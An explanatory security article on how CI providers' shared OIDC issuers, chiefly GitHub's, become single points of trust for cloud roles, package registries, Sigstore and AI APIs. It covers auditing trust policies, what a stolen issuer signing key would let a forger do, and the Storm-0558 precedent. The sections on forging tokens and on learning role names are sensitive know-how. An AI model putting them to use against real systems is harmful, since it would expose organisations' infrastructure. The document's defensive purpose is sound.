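# CI providers' OIDC token issuers as shared single points of trust

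## How a build job proves its identity to a cloud account

A continuous integration (CI) provider, such as GitHub Actions, GitLab CI or CircleCI, is a service that builds, tests and deploys code automatically. Continuous integration is the practice of merging and checking small changes as they arrive. Developers keep their code in a repository, a folder of files with its full history, along with a workflow file that lists the commands the provider should run when something changes. Each batch of commands is a job. A job that only runs tests may need nothing beyond the machine it runs on. A job that deploys software has to copy files into the company's cloud account and restart servers there, so the cloud needs a way to distinguish that job's requests from anyone else's.

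Since 2021, jobs on GitHub have been able to identify themselves with signed tokens. The tokens use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service, the issuer, sign statements about identity that another service, the relying party, can check and accept. Here the issuer is GitHub and the relying party is the cloud. Most GitHub customers use the same issuer address, which makes GitHub a shared issuer in the terms of AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*; a private issuer has an address that belongs to one organisation. Thousands of organisations therefore rely on a few signing keys that they do not control.

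A hypothetical AI developer has 900 repositories on GitHub and 120 cloud roles that trust GitHub's issuer. A role is a named set of permissions that a caller can take on temporarily. Fifteen of these roles can change production systems, and three can read the storage that holds the company's model weights, the trained parameters that anyone with a copy could use to run the model.

### What stored access keys cost

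In the older method, an administrator creates a long-lived access key in the cloud account and copies it into the CI provider's secret store, and the job presents that copy on every run. *OpenID Connect*, GitHub's introduction to its token system, names this duplication as the drawback. Anyone who obtains the key can use it until someone revokes it.

*The Missing sub Condition*, a practitioner's blog post on trackr.live, lists the usual problems with long-lived keys: a key leaked in a public repository, a key remained after the engineer who made it had left, or people were afraid to replace a key because three pipelines used it and no one knew which ones. The post doesn't say how often these problems occurred. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) cites earlier research that found long-lived credentials to be among the most common causes of cloud data breaches, but it doesn't give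 a figure either.

Tokens do away with the stored copy. The job asks for a new token when it needs one, and the token expires within minutes.

### One job, step by step

Suppose the example company has a repository called `model-deploy`, with a job that copies new weights to the servers that run the model. The job needs an Amazon Web Services (AWS) role, one of the three roles that can read weight storage.

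The job first has to show the issuer which job it is, using a bootstrap credential that GitHub puts on the runner, the machine that executes the job, along with the address to send it to. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* describes the credential as a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The workflow file must also grant the job the `id-token: write` permission. Despite its name, this permission lets the job fetch an identity token and gives it no write access to anything else.

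The job sends the bootstrap credential to the issuer and names the service the token is for. The issuer then writes an ID token, a short-lived statement about this one job. The facts in the token, such as the repository, the branch (the line of development the code came from) and the time, are called claims. The issuer fills in every claim except the intended recipient from GitHub's records of the run.

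Next the issuer signs the token with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly this text, but cannot use the public key to sign anything. If someone alters a single character of the token, the check fails.

In the next step, the token exchange, the job sends the signed token to AWS's token service and names the role it wants. According to AWS's manual page for the request, *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the caller needs no AWS credentials. The token is the only proof of identity AWS receives, and AWS then tests it.

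1. AWS reads the issuer's address in the token and looks for a matching issuer that an administrator has registered in the account.
2. It finds the issuer's discovery document, a public file at the issuer's address followed by `/.well-known/openid-configuration`. The document gives the location of the JSON Web Key Set (JWKS), the published list of the issuer's public keys.
3. It picks the key whose ID matches the one in the token's header, and checks the signature with it.
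4. It checks that the token names the right audience and has not expired.
5. It compares the subject, and any other claims the role's owner has listed, with the role's trust policy, the rule that sets out who may use the role.

The token needs a key ID because a JWKS can list several keys at once, which lets an issuer add a new key before retiring the old one. AWS's *Create an OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity provider in IAM* gives a limit of 100 RSA keys and 100 elliptic-curve keys, the only two types AWS accepts. If AWS cannot reach the issuer to verify a token, the exchange fails, so the company's deployments depend on the issuer being available as well as trustworthy.

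The standard blocks one obvious kind of forgery, in which the forger attaches their own key to the token. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* advises issuers against putting keys, or links to keys, in the token's header. Relying parties instead learn where the keys are from the discovery document. *OpenID Connect Discovery 1.0* requires the issuer address in that document to be identical to the one in the token.

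If every check passes, AWS returns temporary credentials (an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token) that let the job do whatever the role's permissions allow. GitHub's introduction describes the cloud credential as valid for a single job, but AWS credentials expire after a set time, not when the job ends. The default is one hour. A caller can request anything from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between one and twelve hours. A job that finishes in four minutes can therefore leave behind credentials that work for most of an hour, and a token that expires in five minutes can be exchanged for credentials that last twelve hours if the role allows it. The maximum is worth checking for the three roles that can read weights.

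### A token and the trust policy that matches it

An ID token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), made up of a header, a body of claims and a signature. The encoding makes the token compact, but anyone who obtains the token can read it. The `model-deploy` job's token would look like the example below, which is decoded, shortened and shown without its signature. The layout and times follow GitHub's published example.

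```json
{
  "typ": "JWT",
  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "example-key-id"
}
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-ai/model-deploy:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "repository": "example-ai/model-deploy",
  "repository_id": "74",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "runner_environment": "github-hosted",
  "iat": 1632493567,
  "exp": 1632493867
}
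```

The header comes first. `typ` gives the format, `alg` the signing method (RS256 is a common one that uses RSA keys), and `kid` the ID of the key that checks the signature. The claims follow:

- `iss` is the issuer's address, the same for every organisation on the shared issuer.
- `aud`, the audience claim, is the relying party the token is for. GitHub fills in the web address of the repository's owner unless the job asks for something else. Here the job has asked for AWS's token service.
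- `sub`, the subject claim, identifies whom the token speaks for: the `main` branch of the repository `model-deploy`, which belongs to the organisation `example-ai`.
- `repository` and `ref` repeat the repository and branch as separate facts, and `repository_id` is a number that stays the same if someone renames the repository.
- `runner_environment` records whether the job ran on GitHub's machines or the customer's own.
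- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 300 seconds apart.

OpenID Connect began as a way for people to log in to applications, and the standard defines the subject as an identifier for a person, unique within the issuer and "never reassigned". CI providers use the subject to identify a job instead. GitHub's original subject format did not prevent reassignment, because it contained only names. If an organisation gave up its name and someone else registered it, the new owner could produce the same subject. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 also have ID numbers in the subject, as in `repo:example-ai@123456/model-deploy@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`. Older repositories keep the old form until their owners opt in or someone renames or transfers them. A company with 900 repositories is likely to have both forms for some time, and each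 trust policy has to match the form its repository uses.

This trust policy, on the role that reads the weights, accepts the token above:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
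      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-ai/model-deploy:ref:refs/heads/main",
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`Version` is the edition of AWS's policy language, not the date the company wrote the policy. `Statement` holds the rule, and `Effect` makes it a permission rather than a prohibition. `Action` is the token exchange. `Principal` names the issuer, as registered in AWS account 123456789012. Under `Condition`, `StringEquals` requires an exact match on both lines inside it. A separate permissions policy controls what the job may do once it has the role.

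The policy's `aud` condition stops someone from presenting AWS with a token meant for another service. It doesn't distinguish one company from another, because all GitHub customers use the same value, as Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* points out. Only the `sub` condition in this policy keeps out other customers' jobs. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* warns that without a limit on the subject, jobs from organisations outside the customer's control can assume the role.

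Datadog Security Labs found roles in live use with that gap, including one in an account of the UK's Government Digital Service. The team there had written a correct subject condition in Terraform, a language for describing cloud set-ups, but had used two blocks named `StringEquals`. Terraform kept the second and silently discarded the first, which held the subject. The role could read and change private copies of government code. The agency fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report, and its logs showed no exploitation. A reviewer could easily have approved the Terraform file, which is a good reason to check the deployed policy in the cloud account.

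AWS now refuses to save a new or edited trust policy for GitHub's issuer if the subject condition is missing or consists only of a wildcard, a symbol that matches any text. Datadog dates the restriction to June 2025 and notes that roles from before then can still have this flaw, so the example company would need to check the older ones among its 120 policies.

The subject condition can also be looser or tighter than the one above. Setting it to `repo:example-ai/model-deploy:*`, with a matching rule that allows wildcards, admits every branch of the repository. A company can instead tie the role to an environment, GitHub's name for a deployment target such as `prod`. The subject then ends in `environment:prod` and no longer contains the branch, so any limit on which branches can deploy has to come from the environment's own rules.

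Since February 2026, AWS trust policies have been able to check selected claims from GitHub, CircleCI, Google and Oracle's cloud in addition to the audience and subject (AWS, 2026). GitHub's set-up guide for AWS still has an outdated note that AWS does not support custom claims.

### What the cloud takes on faith

AWS can verify that a token is well formed, current and correctly signed, and that it matches the policy. But it has to assume that only GitHub holds the signing key, that the claims are true, and that the public keys it fetched (the JWKS) are GitHub's.

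A signature proves that someone used the private key, but not who used it. The discovery standard forbids issuers to publish private keys in a JWKS, and AWS returns an error if it finds one. These measures guard against accidental publication but not theft. All 120 of the example company's roles depend on the issuer keeping its private key secret, whereas a stolen access key would have given access only to what that one key could reach.

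AWS checks the claims by comparing the text in the token with the text in the policy. The exchange gives AWS no way to verify that the job ran on the `main` branch of `model-deploy`, or that the job itself requested the token rather than someone who had copied its bootstrap credential. AWS's activity log doesn't provide independent evidence either, because it records the subject as it appears in the token, so a false subject looks the same as a true one.

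AWS fetches the JWKS over an ordinary encrypted web connection. To check that it has reached the right server, it relies on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for which server belongs to which web name. If it cannot verify the server's certificate that way, it falls back on certificate thumbprints that the customer has stored. A valid certificate shows that the file came from a server entitled to use the issuer's name, but not that the issuer meant to publish the keys in it.

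## Finding which issuers an organisation depends on and what is shared

The example company's cloud accounts contain 120 AWS roles that trust GitHub's issuer. The jobs that use those roles may also use tokens from that issuer to publish packages, sign software or call another company's AI models. An administrator can look for these dependencies in the relying parties' trust rules and in the workflow files, which show the jobs that ask for tokens.

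### Trust rules in the cloud

AWS keeps a separate list of registered issuers in each account, so the search has to cover every account. `aws iam list-open-id-connect-providers` lists the issuers, and `aws iam list-roles` lists each role with its trust policy, which has the issuer in its `Principal` line. The roles need checking too, because a role can trust Google, Facebook or Amazon Cognito, AWS's own login service, without any entry on the list of issuers. AWS has these three built in and asks customers not to register them.

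Some issuer addresses have a path after the host name, and AWS includes that path in every condition's name, as Allam and Arderne (2026) learned from building an issuer for the job-running service Trigger.dev (*Some things to consider when building an OIDC issuer*). A search for `token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub` would therefore miss a policy that uses `token.actions.githubusercontent.com/example-ai:sub`, but searching for the host name alone finds both forms.

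In Google Cloud, an administrator registers the issuer as a provider in a workload identity pool, then lets identities from that pool act as a service account (an identity for software), so the places to look are the pool and the service account. Azure keeps the issuer and subject in federated credentials attached to an application or a managed identity. Companies that keep passwords in HashiCorp Vault should check there too, because Vault can accept GitHub's tokens and may hold the long-lived credentials that those tokens were supposed to replace.

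Workflow files can reveal relying parties that nobody remembered. On GitHub, the text to search for is `id-token: write`. On GitLab it is `id_tokens`, which lists an audience for each token; the sample GitLab job in npm's instructions requests one token for npm and another for the signing service Sigstore. CircleCI automatically puts tokens in every job's environment variables, so the search there is for jobs that use `CIRCLE_OIDC_TOKEN` or the command `circleci run oidc get`.

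The audience usually identifies the relying party, but it may not appear in the workflow file. Many GitHub workflows use ready-made steps called actions, which can request the token themselves. For example, the Azure login action sets the audience to `api://AzureADTokenExchange` by default.

Adopting new AI tools can add roles to the list. Anthropic's instructions for running its coding tool in GitHub workflows suggest limiting the AWS role to a subject such as `repo:your-org/your-repo:*`. This pattern excludes other repositories but matches jobs from every branch and pull request in the named repository.

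### Package registries, signing services and AI companies

Under trusted publishing, a package registry accepts a CI provider's token in place of an upload password. For an AI developer, the main risk is a false release of a library that its customers install.

PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, publishes the clearest figures on the adoption of trusted publishing. PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using it and found that it accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded in the previous year. Total uploads grew from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025, and PyPI (2025) reported that the share coming through trusted publishing also rose. PyPI now accepts self-managed GitLab servers and, for organisations, custom issuers.

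npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, accepts tokens from GitHub Actions, GitLab CI and CircleCI. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) puts the coverage at "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider". That is the share of publishers who could use tokens, and it doesn't show how many do.

A single npm package can have up to ten trusted publishers, so it may depend on several issuers. Older upload tokens also keep working unless a maintainer turns them off, which leaves the package exposed to a stolen token as well as a failure at the issuer. The inventory should record both the trusted publishers and any tokens that still work. Some of the publishers may have expired. npm doesn't check a publisher's details when someone saves them, so a new publisher expires if it isn't used to publish successfully within two days.

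Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, is harder to inventory. *Sign OCI containers & other artifacts using Sigstore Cosign* (Amihod, 2025) describes how a job sends its ID token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and receives a certificate that is valid for minutes. The job signs the software with a temporary key, a public log records the signature, and the signing tool deletes the key. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* explains that Fulcio copies subject-related claims from the token into the certificate, so anyone who later checks the signature relies on what the CI provider wrote in the token.

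The company doesn't have to register with Fulcio first. Sigstore's operators maintain the list of issuers, which can include address patterns as well as exact addresses, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio Streamlines Onboarding for CI Identity Providers*. This dependency appears wherever someone verifies a signature, such as on a production server that checks an image before running it. The verifier specifies the expected issuer and identity. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* lists these values for GitHub Actions, GitLab CI, Buildkite and Codefresh. Fulcio has also accepted CircleCI's tokens since December 2025.

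AI companies' APIs also accept these tokens. Anthropic, for example, exchanges them for temporary access to its Claude models. Each exchange rule must restrict which tokens it accepts by subject, other claims or both, and by default it gives the same access as an API key for one workspace. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* warns that the method is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider". Access lasts at most twice the time the token has left, with a minimum of one minute. A GitHub token with five minutes left therefore gives no more than ten minutes of access, compared with up to twelve hours on AWS.

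OpenAI accepts GitHub tokens for its API and its coding tool, Codex. For the API, OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* recommends matching the repository, branch and workflow file exactly, and warns against a rule that checks only who owns the repository. At the example company, such a rule would admit jobs from all 900 repositories. An AI developer that lets its customers log in this way also becomes a relying party, and someone with a false token could get into those customers' accounts.

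### Addresses, keys and claims

Customers of a CI provider may share the issuer's address, its signing keys and the service that writes the claims. Customers who share an address also share keys, because a relying party fetches one JWKS for that address and accepts a token signed with any suitable key in it. Customers with separate addresses may still share keys, since two JWKS files can list the same public key.

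| Service | Issuer address | Who uses the address | Signing keys | Who runs the service that writes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, common address | `token.actions.githubusercontent.com` | GitHub.com customers by default | Common to those customers | GitHub |
| GitHub, enterprise address | The common address followed by `/<enterpriseSlug>` | One enterprise | Same as the common address, according to Datadog | GitHub |
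| GitHub Enterprise Server | `<hostname>/_services/token` | One customer | Customer's installation | Customer |
| GitLab.com | `gitlab.com` | All GitLab.com customers | Common to those customers | GitLab |
| Self-managed GitLab | The customer's own GitLab address | One customer | Customer's installation | Customer |
| CircleCI cloud | `oidc.circleci.com/org/<organization_id>` | One organisation | Unconfirmed | CircleCI |
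| Vercel, team issuer | A separate address for each team | One team | Unconfirmed | Vercel |

Administrators on GitHub's enterprise plan can turn on the enterprise address, which changes the `iss` claim in the company's tokens to that address. GitHub presents this as a way to ensure that only the enterprise's own repositories can reach its cloud resources. The keys stay the same, as Datadog Security Labs noted in 2023. Some GitHub customers use GHE.com, where each enterprise has its own subdomain and matching issuer address, but GitHub's reference doesn't specify whether those addresses have separate keys.

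CircleCI gives every organisation its own issuer address from the start. *Using OpenID Connect tokens in jobs* describes the address and the claims in detail but doesn't mention whether organisations have separate keys, so that question remains open. According to *OIDC tokens with custom claims*, a job can also request a token whose issuer is the common CircleCI address, `https://oidc.circleci.com`. A company that believes it uses only its own address should search its trust rules for the common one too.

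Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also has both kinds of address. Its team issuers date from October 2024, and its global address, `oidc.vercel.com`, is still on AWS's list of shared issuers.

JWKS files are public, so a customer can check whether two issuer addresses share keys. They can open the discovery document at each address, follow it to the JWKS, and compare the public keys as well as their key IDs. A matching key means that one private key can sign tokens for both addresses. Even if all the keys differ, the private keys may still be on the same machines and controlled by the same staff, so a break-in could expose all of them.

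If the customer runs the CI software, its tokens don't depend on the provider's central signing key. On CircleCI Server, the self-hosted version, the customer generates the signing key and adds it to the configuration, according to CircleCI's support instructions. But the customer then has to protect the key and the service that writes the claims. GitHub Enterprise Server also lacks GitHub's new subjects with ID numbers.

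#### What a separate address protects

Suppose someone at the example company forgets the subject condition when creating a role that can read weights. If the role trusts GitHub's common issuer address, a job in any repository on GitHub could use it, whereas only the company's own jobs could if the role trusts an address that belongs to the company. Allam and Arderne write that Trigger.dev gave each customer organisation a separate issuer address for this reason.

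The company would still have a serious problem, because a job in the least protected of its 900 repositories could now read the weights. It's easy to end up in this position with CircleCI, because the basic AWS instructions in its guide limit the role to the organisation but leave it open to all the organisation's projects. The conditions that limit it to one project come later, under advanced usage.

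GitHub's enterprise issuer address helps guard against mistakes in a company's own trust policies, but not against theft of GitHub's shared signing key. The issuer's address is a claim inside the token, so someone who holds the key can write in any address. The relying party would then fetch the JWKS for the company's address, find the matching public key there and accept the signature.

The company needs its inventory before it switches to the enterprise address. Once the setting changes, its tokens will carry the new issuer, and relying parties configured for the old one will reject them. All 120 roles would need new trust policies, and the company would have to confirm that each package registry and AI company accepts the new address.

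### What the clouds require

AWS counts an issuer as private even if the organisation that has the address is just one customer of a larger service. AWS therefore counts CircleCI's per-organisation addresses as private, regardless of who holds the keys.

AWS won't save a trust policy for GitHub unless it has a subject condition. This is one of AWS's identity-provider controls, which apply to the shared issuers it recognises. Policies for GitLab.com, Buildkite, Codefresh and Terraform Cloud must also check the subject, while those for Vercel's global address and Pulumi Cloud must check the audience. AWS doesn't require any particular claim for private issuers. It doesn't list CircleCI's common address among the shared issuers, so it may not require one in policies that trust that address either.

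AWS's controls have changed. In February 2026, Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation*, tried to save a GitHub policy without a condition on the subject claim (`sub`), and AWS rejected it. According to a later version of the AWS manual, for the China regions, AWS accepts a condition on either `sub` or `job_workflow_ref`, the claim that names the reusable workflow (one that other workflows can call) a job runs. If that workflow is in a public repository, outside organisations may be able to call it, so the policy should also limit which repository the job comes from.

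AWS checks an existing policy only when someone edits it, so roles that nobody has touched are the most likely to have no subject condition. The controls also can't verify that a policy names the right organisation, so they would accept a misspelled name. They would also accept a wildcard that covers all the company's repositories.

It isn't clear how many roles still lack a subject condition. In its 2023 research, Datadog collected more than 500 role names from workflow files in public repositories, covering over 275 AWS accounts. It then tested whether each role would accept a token from a repository Datadog controlled. Datadog reported that "a number of" them did, but didn't give the figure. It blamed unofficial guides with insecure examples and a poor understanding of how the checks work. The sample left out roles that appear only in private repositories.

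A company can search its own logs for signs that outsiders have used such a role. This query, adapted from Datadog's, runs on CloudTrail Lake, AWS's tool for searching its activity log. It finds successful and failed exchanges in which a GitHub token's subject doesn't belong to the example company:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM <event-data-store-id>
WHERE eventName = 'AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity'
  AND userIdentity.username NOT LIKE 'repo:example-ai/%'
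  AND userIdentity.username NOT LIKE 'repo:example-ai@123456/%'
  AND userIdentity.identityprovider LIKE '%token.actions.githubusercontent.com%'
ORDER BY eventTime DESC
```

Datadog's original query has only one line for the company's name. The second line here covers the newer subjects with ID numbers, which would otherwise appear as outsiders. Customised subjects that no longer begin with `repo:` will also need a line. An outside subject on a successful exchange is a strong sign that the trust policy is too loose. An empty result is weaker evidence that the policy is sound, since a role can be open to everyone without any outsider having tried it.

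GitHub advises setting at least one condition for every cloud, so that untrusted repositories can't gain access. In its Azure example, the administrator enters the full subject as plain text. Its Google Cloud example is an expression that compares the token's subject with the expected one.

CircleCI's instructions for Google Cloud require an issuer, an allowed audience and a mapping from the token's claims to Google's own fields, but leave further conditions on the service account optional. A reviewer should read the mapping as well as the conditions. Google limits its subject field to 127 bytes, and CircleCI's newest subjects can be longer, so CircleCI suggests a shorter value made from the organisation and user IDs. That value omits the project and branch, so a rule that matches only the shortened subject can't distinguish a deployment from a test when the same person runs both.

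### The example company's inventory

Suppose the company also finds that it publishes a client library on PyPI and npm, signs container images through Sigstore, and runs a test job that compares its model with OpenAI's. All of these use GitHub's shared issuer address.

| Relying party | What trusts the issuer | What an accepted token allows | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 120 roles, of which 15 can change production systems and 3 can read weight storage | Whatever the role permits | Subject condition in the live policy, date of last edit, maximum session length |
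| PyPI | 1 package | Publishing a new version of the Python library | Whether old upload tokens still work |
| npm | 1 package | Publishing a new version of the JavaScript library | Other trusted publishers, and whether old upload tokens still work |
| Sigstore | Production servers that verify image signatures | A certificate in the name of the company's workflow | Which issuer and workflow the servers insist on |
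| OpenAI's API | 1 service account | Calls to OpenAI's models on the company's account | Whether the rule names a repository, branch and workflow file |

The three roles that can read weights come first, then the 15 that can change production. Each role needs a named owner, because someone who knows the job has to decide which repository and branch should be able to use that role.

The table also shows where two safeguards would fail together. The production servers run an image only if its Sigstore signature names the right workflow, but this check is not an independent defence against misuse of a deployment role. Sigstore and AWS both rely on GitHub to identify the running workflow, so a false token that AWS accepts could also obtain a valid signature for a malicious image.

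## Working out what a stolen signing key would allow

Someone with a copy of GitHub's signing key could forge a token for any repository whose tokens come from GitHub's common issuer address, even if the job named in the token does not exist.

GitHub normally fills in a token's claims from its records of the run. A forger with the key can instead choose any organisation, repository, branch, environment and audience. The forger can also set the expiry time and sign a new token whenever the old one expires, so a five-minute lifetime limits the use of a stolen token but not of a stolen key.

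Stricter conditions on the claims don't stop someone with the stolen key. Whether the role for `model-deploy` accepts only jobs from the `main` branch or only jobs in the `prod` environment, the forger can write a matching subject. The forger also bypasses any approval the environment requires, because GitHub asks for approval before it starts a job, and forging a token doesn't require running one.

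Many services would accept tokens signed with the stolen key. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* points out that AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, HashiCorp Vault and the package registries all grant access based on the claims in GitHub's token, and that their rules almost always match the subject claim against a string. The key would not give access to a role that trusts only another issuer, such as a self-managed GitLab server with its own keys.

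### What the forger still has to know

To use an AWS role, the forger has to give the role's full name, including the account number, and put the values that the trust policy expects into the token. Companies don't usually protect this information as they would a password. Datadog Security Labs collected its 500 role names from public workflow files, and its researchers expected many other roles to have predictable names such as `github-actions-role`. Subjects follow a standard format, and the branch is often `main`. The ID numbers in newer subjects are harder to guess, but they aren't secret, and GitHub (2026) lets customers preview them.

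Attackers may be able to get these details even if a repository is private. In October 2026, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that hackers had used stolen credentials to enter Meta's GitHub repositories and take source code. Someone who did the same to the example company would find role names and branch names in its workflow files. An intruder who had copied the signing key from GitHub's systems might be able to read customers' private repositories too. An estimate of the damage should therefore assume that the forger knows the role names and the expected claims.

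### What still limits the forger

A forged token lets the forger assume a role, but the role's permissions policy limits what they can do. In the UK Government Digital Service case, the team told Datadog Security Labs that the exposed copies of its code were only a backup, so an intruder couldn't have changed GOV.UK immediately, although restoring from a tampered backup might have changed it later.

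The team restored the missing subject condition, which keeps out other GitHub customers but would not stop someone with GitHub's key. It also removed the role's permission to read the code, since the job only needed to write it. This would also stop a forger from using the role to read the code.

Some rules don't depend on the token. A network condition can refuse requests from outside the company's network, and an organisation-wide denial can block an action for every role it covers, even if the role's own permissions allow it.

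### What the logs would show

GitHub's log would have no entry for a forged token, because GitHub didn't issue it. GitHub therefore couldn't find the forgeries in its own records or tell customers which roles the attacker had used.

The evidence would be in the relying parties' logs, where a false subject looks the same as a true one. The AWS log entry that Datadog Security Labs reproduces also has a session name and the name of the software that made the request, but both come from the caller, so neither proves who the caller was.

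A better sign is an exchange at AWS with no matching job at GitHub. In November 2025, GitHub added a claim called `check_run_id`, which identifies the job that requested a token (GitHub, 2025). A relying party that records this claim can look the job up. Datadog's example of an AWS log entry, which is older, doesn't include the claim, so the company investigating may have to match exchanges to jobs by repository, branch and time instead. That is less reliable for a busy repository, where a forged exchange could fall within minutes of a real deployment.

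### Copied keys, misused signing services and insiders

An attacker who has copied the key can forge tokens from anywhere, without further access to the issuer's systems. Even if GitHub removed the intruder from its network, forged tokens would still work until relying parties stopped accepting the matching public key, which may take some time after GitHub withdraws it. A mathematical weakness in the signature scheme could also let an attacker forge tokens, without any break-in.

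A copied key can remain useful for a long time if nobody revokes it. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reported that the security company GitGuardian had found 474 leaked GitHub App keys that still worked. A GitHub App is an add-on that acts on repositories under its own identity, so each key exposes much less than the issuer's key would.

An issuer can make its signing key harder to copy by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder might still be able to send the module false claims to sign. Cutting off the intruder's access stops new forgeries, but tokens already signed work until they expire, as do any cloud credentials already obtained, which can last up to twelve hours on AWS. If the module records its signatures, the issuer can compare that record with the jobs that actually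 ran. The issuer would still have to replace the key unless it was sure nobody had copied it.

An employee of the CI provider who runs the signing service could request false tokens, and one who handles the key during creation or backup could keep a copy. Removing the employee's access stops new requests but doesn't disable a copied key. Insider misuse may also be harder to notice than an outside attack, because the employee has a legitimate reason to use these systems.

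### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's stolen key

The closest precedent is a 2023 spying campaign against users of Microsoft's email service. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations and individual experts, and Microsoft cooperated.

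Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558, and investigators have linked them to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 they entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and a member of Congress, Don Bacon. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

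The attackers got in with tokens they had signed themselves, using a key Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process led to a major cloud outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys. The 2016 key therefore still worked in 2023.

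#### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

Microsoft had separate keys for consumer and enterprise accounts, so a stolen consumer key should not have given access to the State Department's email. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the problem to September 2018, when the company began publishing both sets of keys at one address for applications that served both kinds of customer. An application that used the combined list had to check both the signature and whether the key was the right one for the type of account.

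Microsoft's code library checked only the signature. When the mail system began using the combined list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did both checks, so they didn't add the missing one. The mail system then accepted tokens for enterprise mailboxes signed with a consumer key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The key could also have given access to other applications, including some from other companies, if they accepted tokens signed with it. Microsoft was confident that the intruders had used the key only for email, and thought they had chosen few targets to reduce the chance of detection.

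#### How a customer noticed

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule searched a log of every opened mailbox item. Staff had recorded which applications normally read the department's mail, so they could look for deviations. The rule had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated these alerts and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

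The log came only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft turned on the same logging for the Commerce Department after the intrusion, but this couldn't recover records of earlier activity. Microsoft first gave the department 21 June as the date the intruders took data, but logs it supplied later showed that they first gained access on 6 June.

Even with the alert, Microsoft took ten days to find the cause. It first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice suggested the intruders were stealing tokens from them. On 26 June Microsoft realised that its identity system had not issued the tokens, and by the end of the next day it was confident that someone had forged them with a stolen key. It had already invalidated the key on 24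 June, according to the Board's timeline. The intruders almost immediately began trying to get back in through phishing, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens no longer worked.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later tried to reproduce the intrusion. It couldn't forge a token without the key, but it reproduced how the intruders read email and concluded that they could not have done so without creating entries in the mailbox log. The victim therefore had a record of the access, even though the issuer had no record of the forgery.

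#### What nobody knows about the theft

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, including an insider who took the key when the company created it and a quantum computer that could break the signature. It found no evidence of an insider or of a break-in to the signing system.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. Microsoft said that the dump had contained the key by mistake, that staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, and that Storm-0558 had then broken into the account of an engineer who could read it.

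Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a dump, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It then said that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading theory was still that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment and that the intruders had reached it through an engineer's account.

Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through the infected device of an engineer who had joined Microsoft when it bought another company. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the theft of the key. It is also unknown when the key was stolen and whether the intruders took others. The Board considered a theft by unknown means more serious than one by known means, because Microsoft couldn't tell whether it had fixed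 the weakness that allowed it.

### How far the comparison with a CI provider goes

Both cases involve a key that many customers depend on and that the relying party finds in a published list. At the example company, the nearest equivalent to the State Department logs that gave the warning would be a log of which role read which weight files, together with a record of what each role normally reads. The company would need to turn this logging on before a theft. Investigators might again begin with the wrong explanation, since a strange exchange at AWS looks more like a stolen token or a hijacked job than a forged token.

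Storm-0558 could enter enterprise mailboxes only because a validation flaw let the mail system accept the wrong key. An attacker with a CI provider's key would need no such flaw to reach so many customers. GitHub's key, for example, is valid for every customer that uses the common issuer address. However, the attacker would need the name of a cloud role and the claims it expects, which are usually harder to find than an email address.

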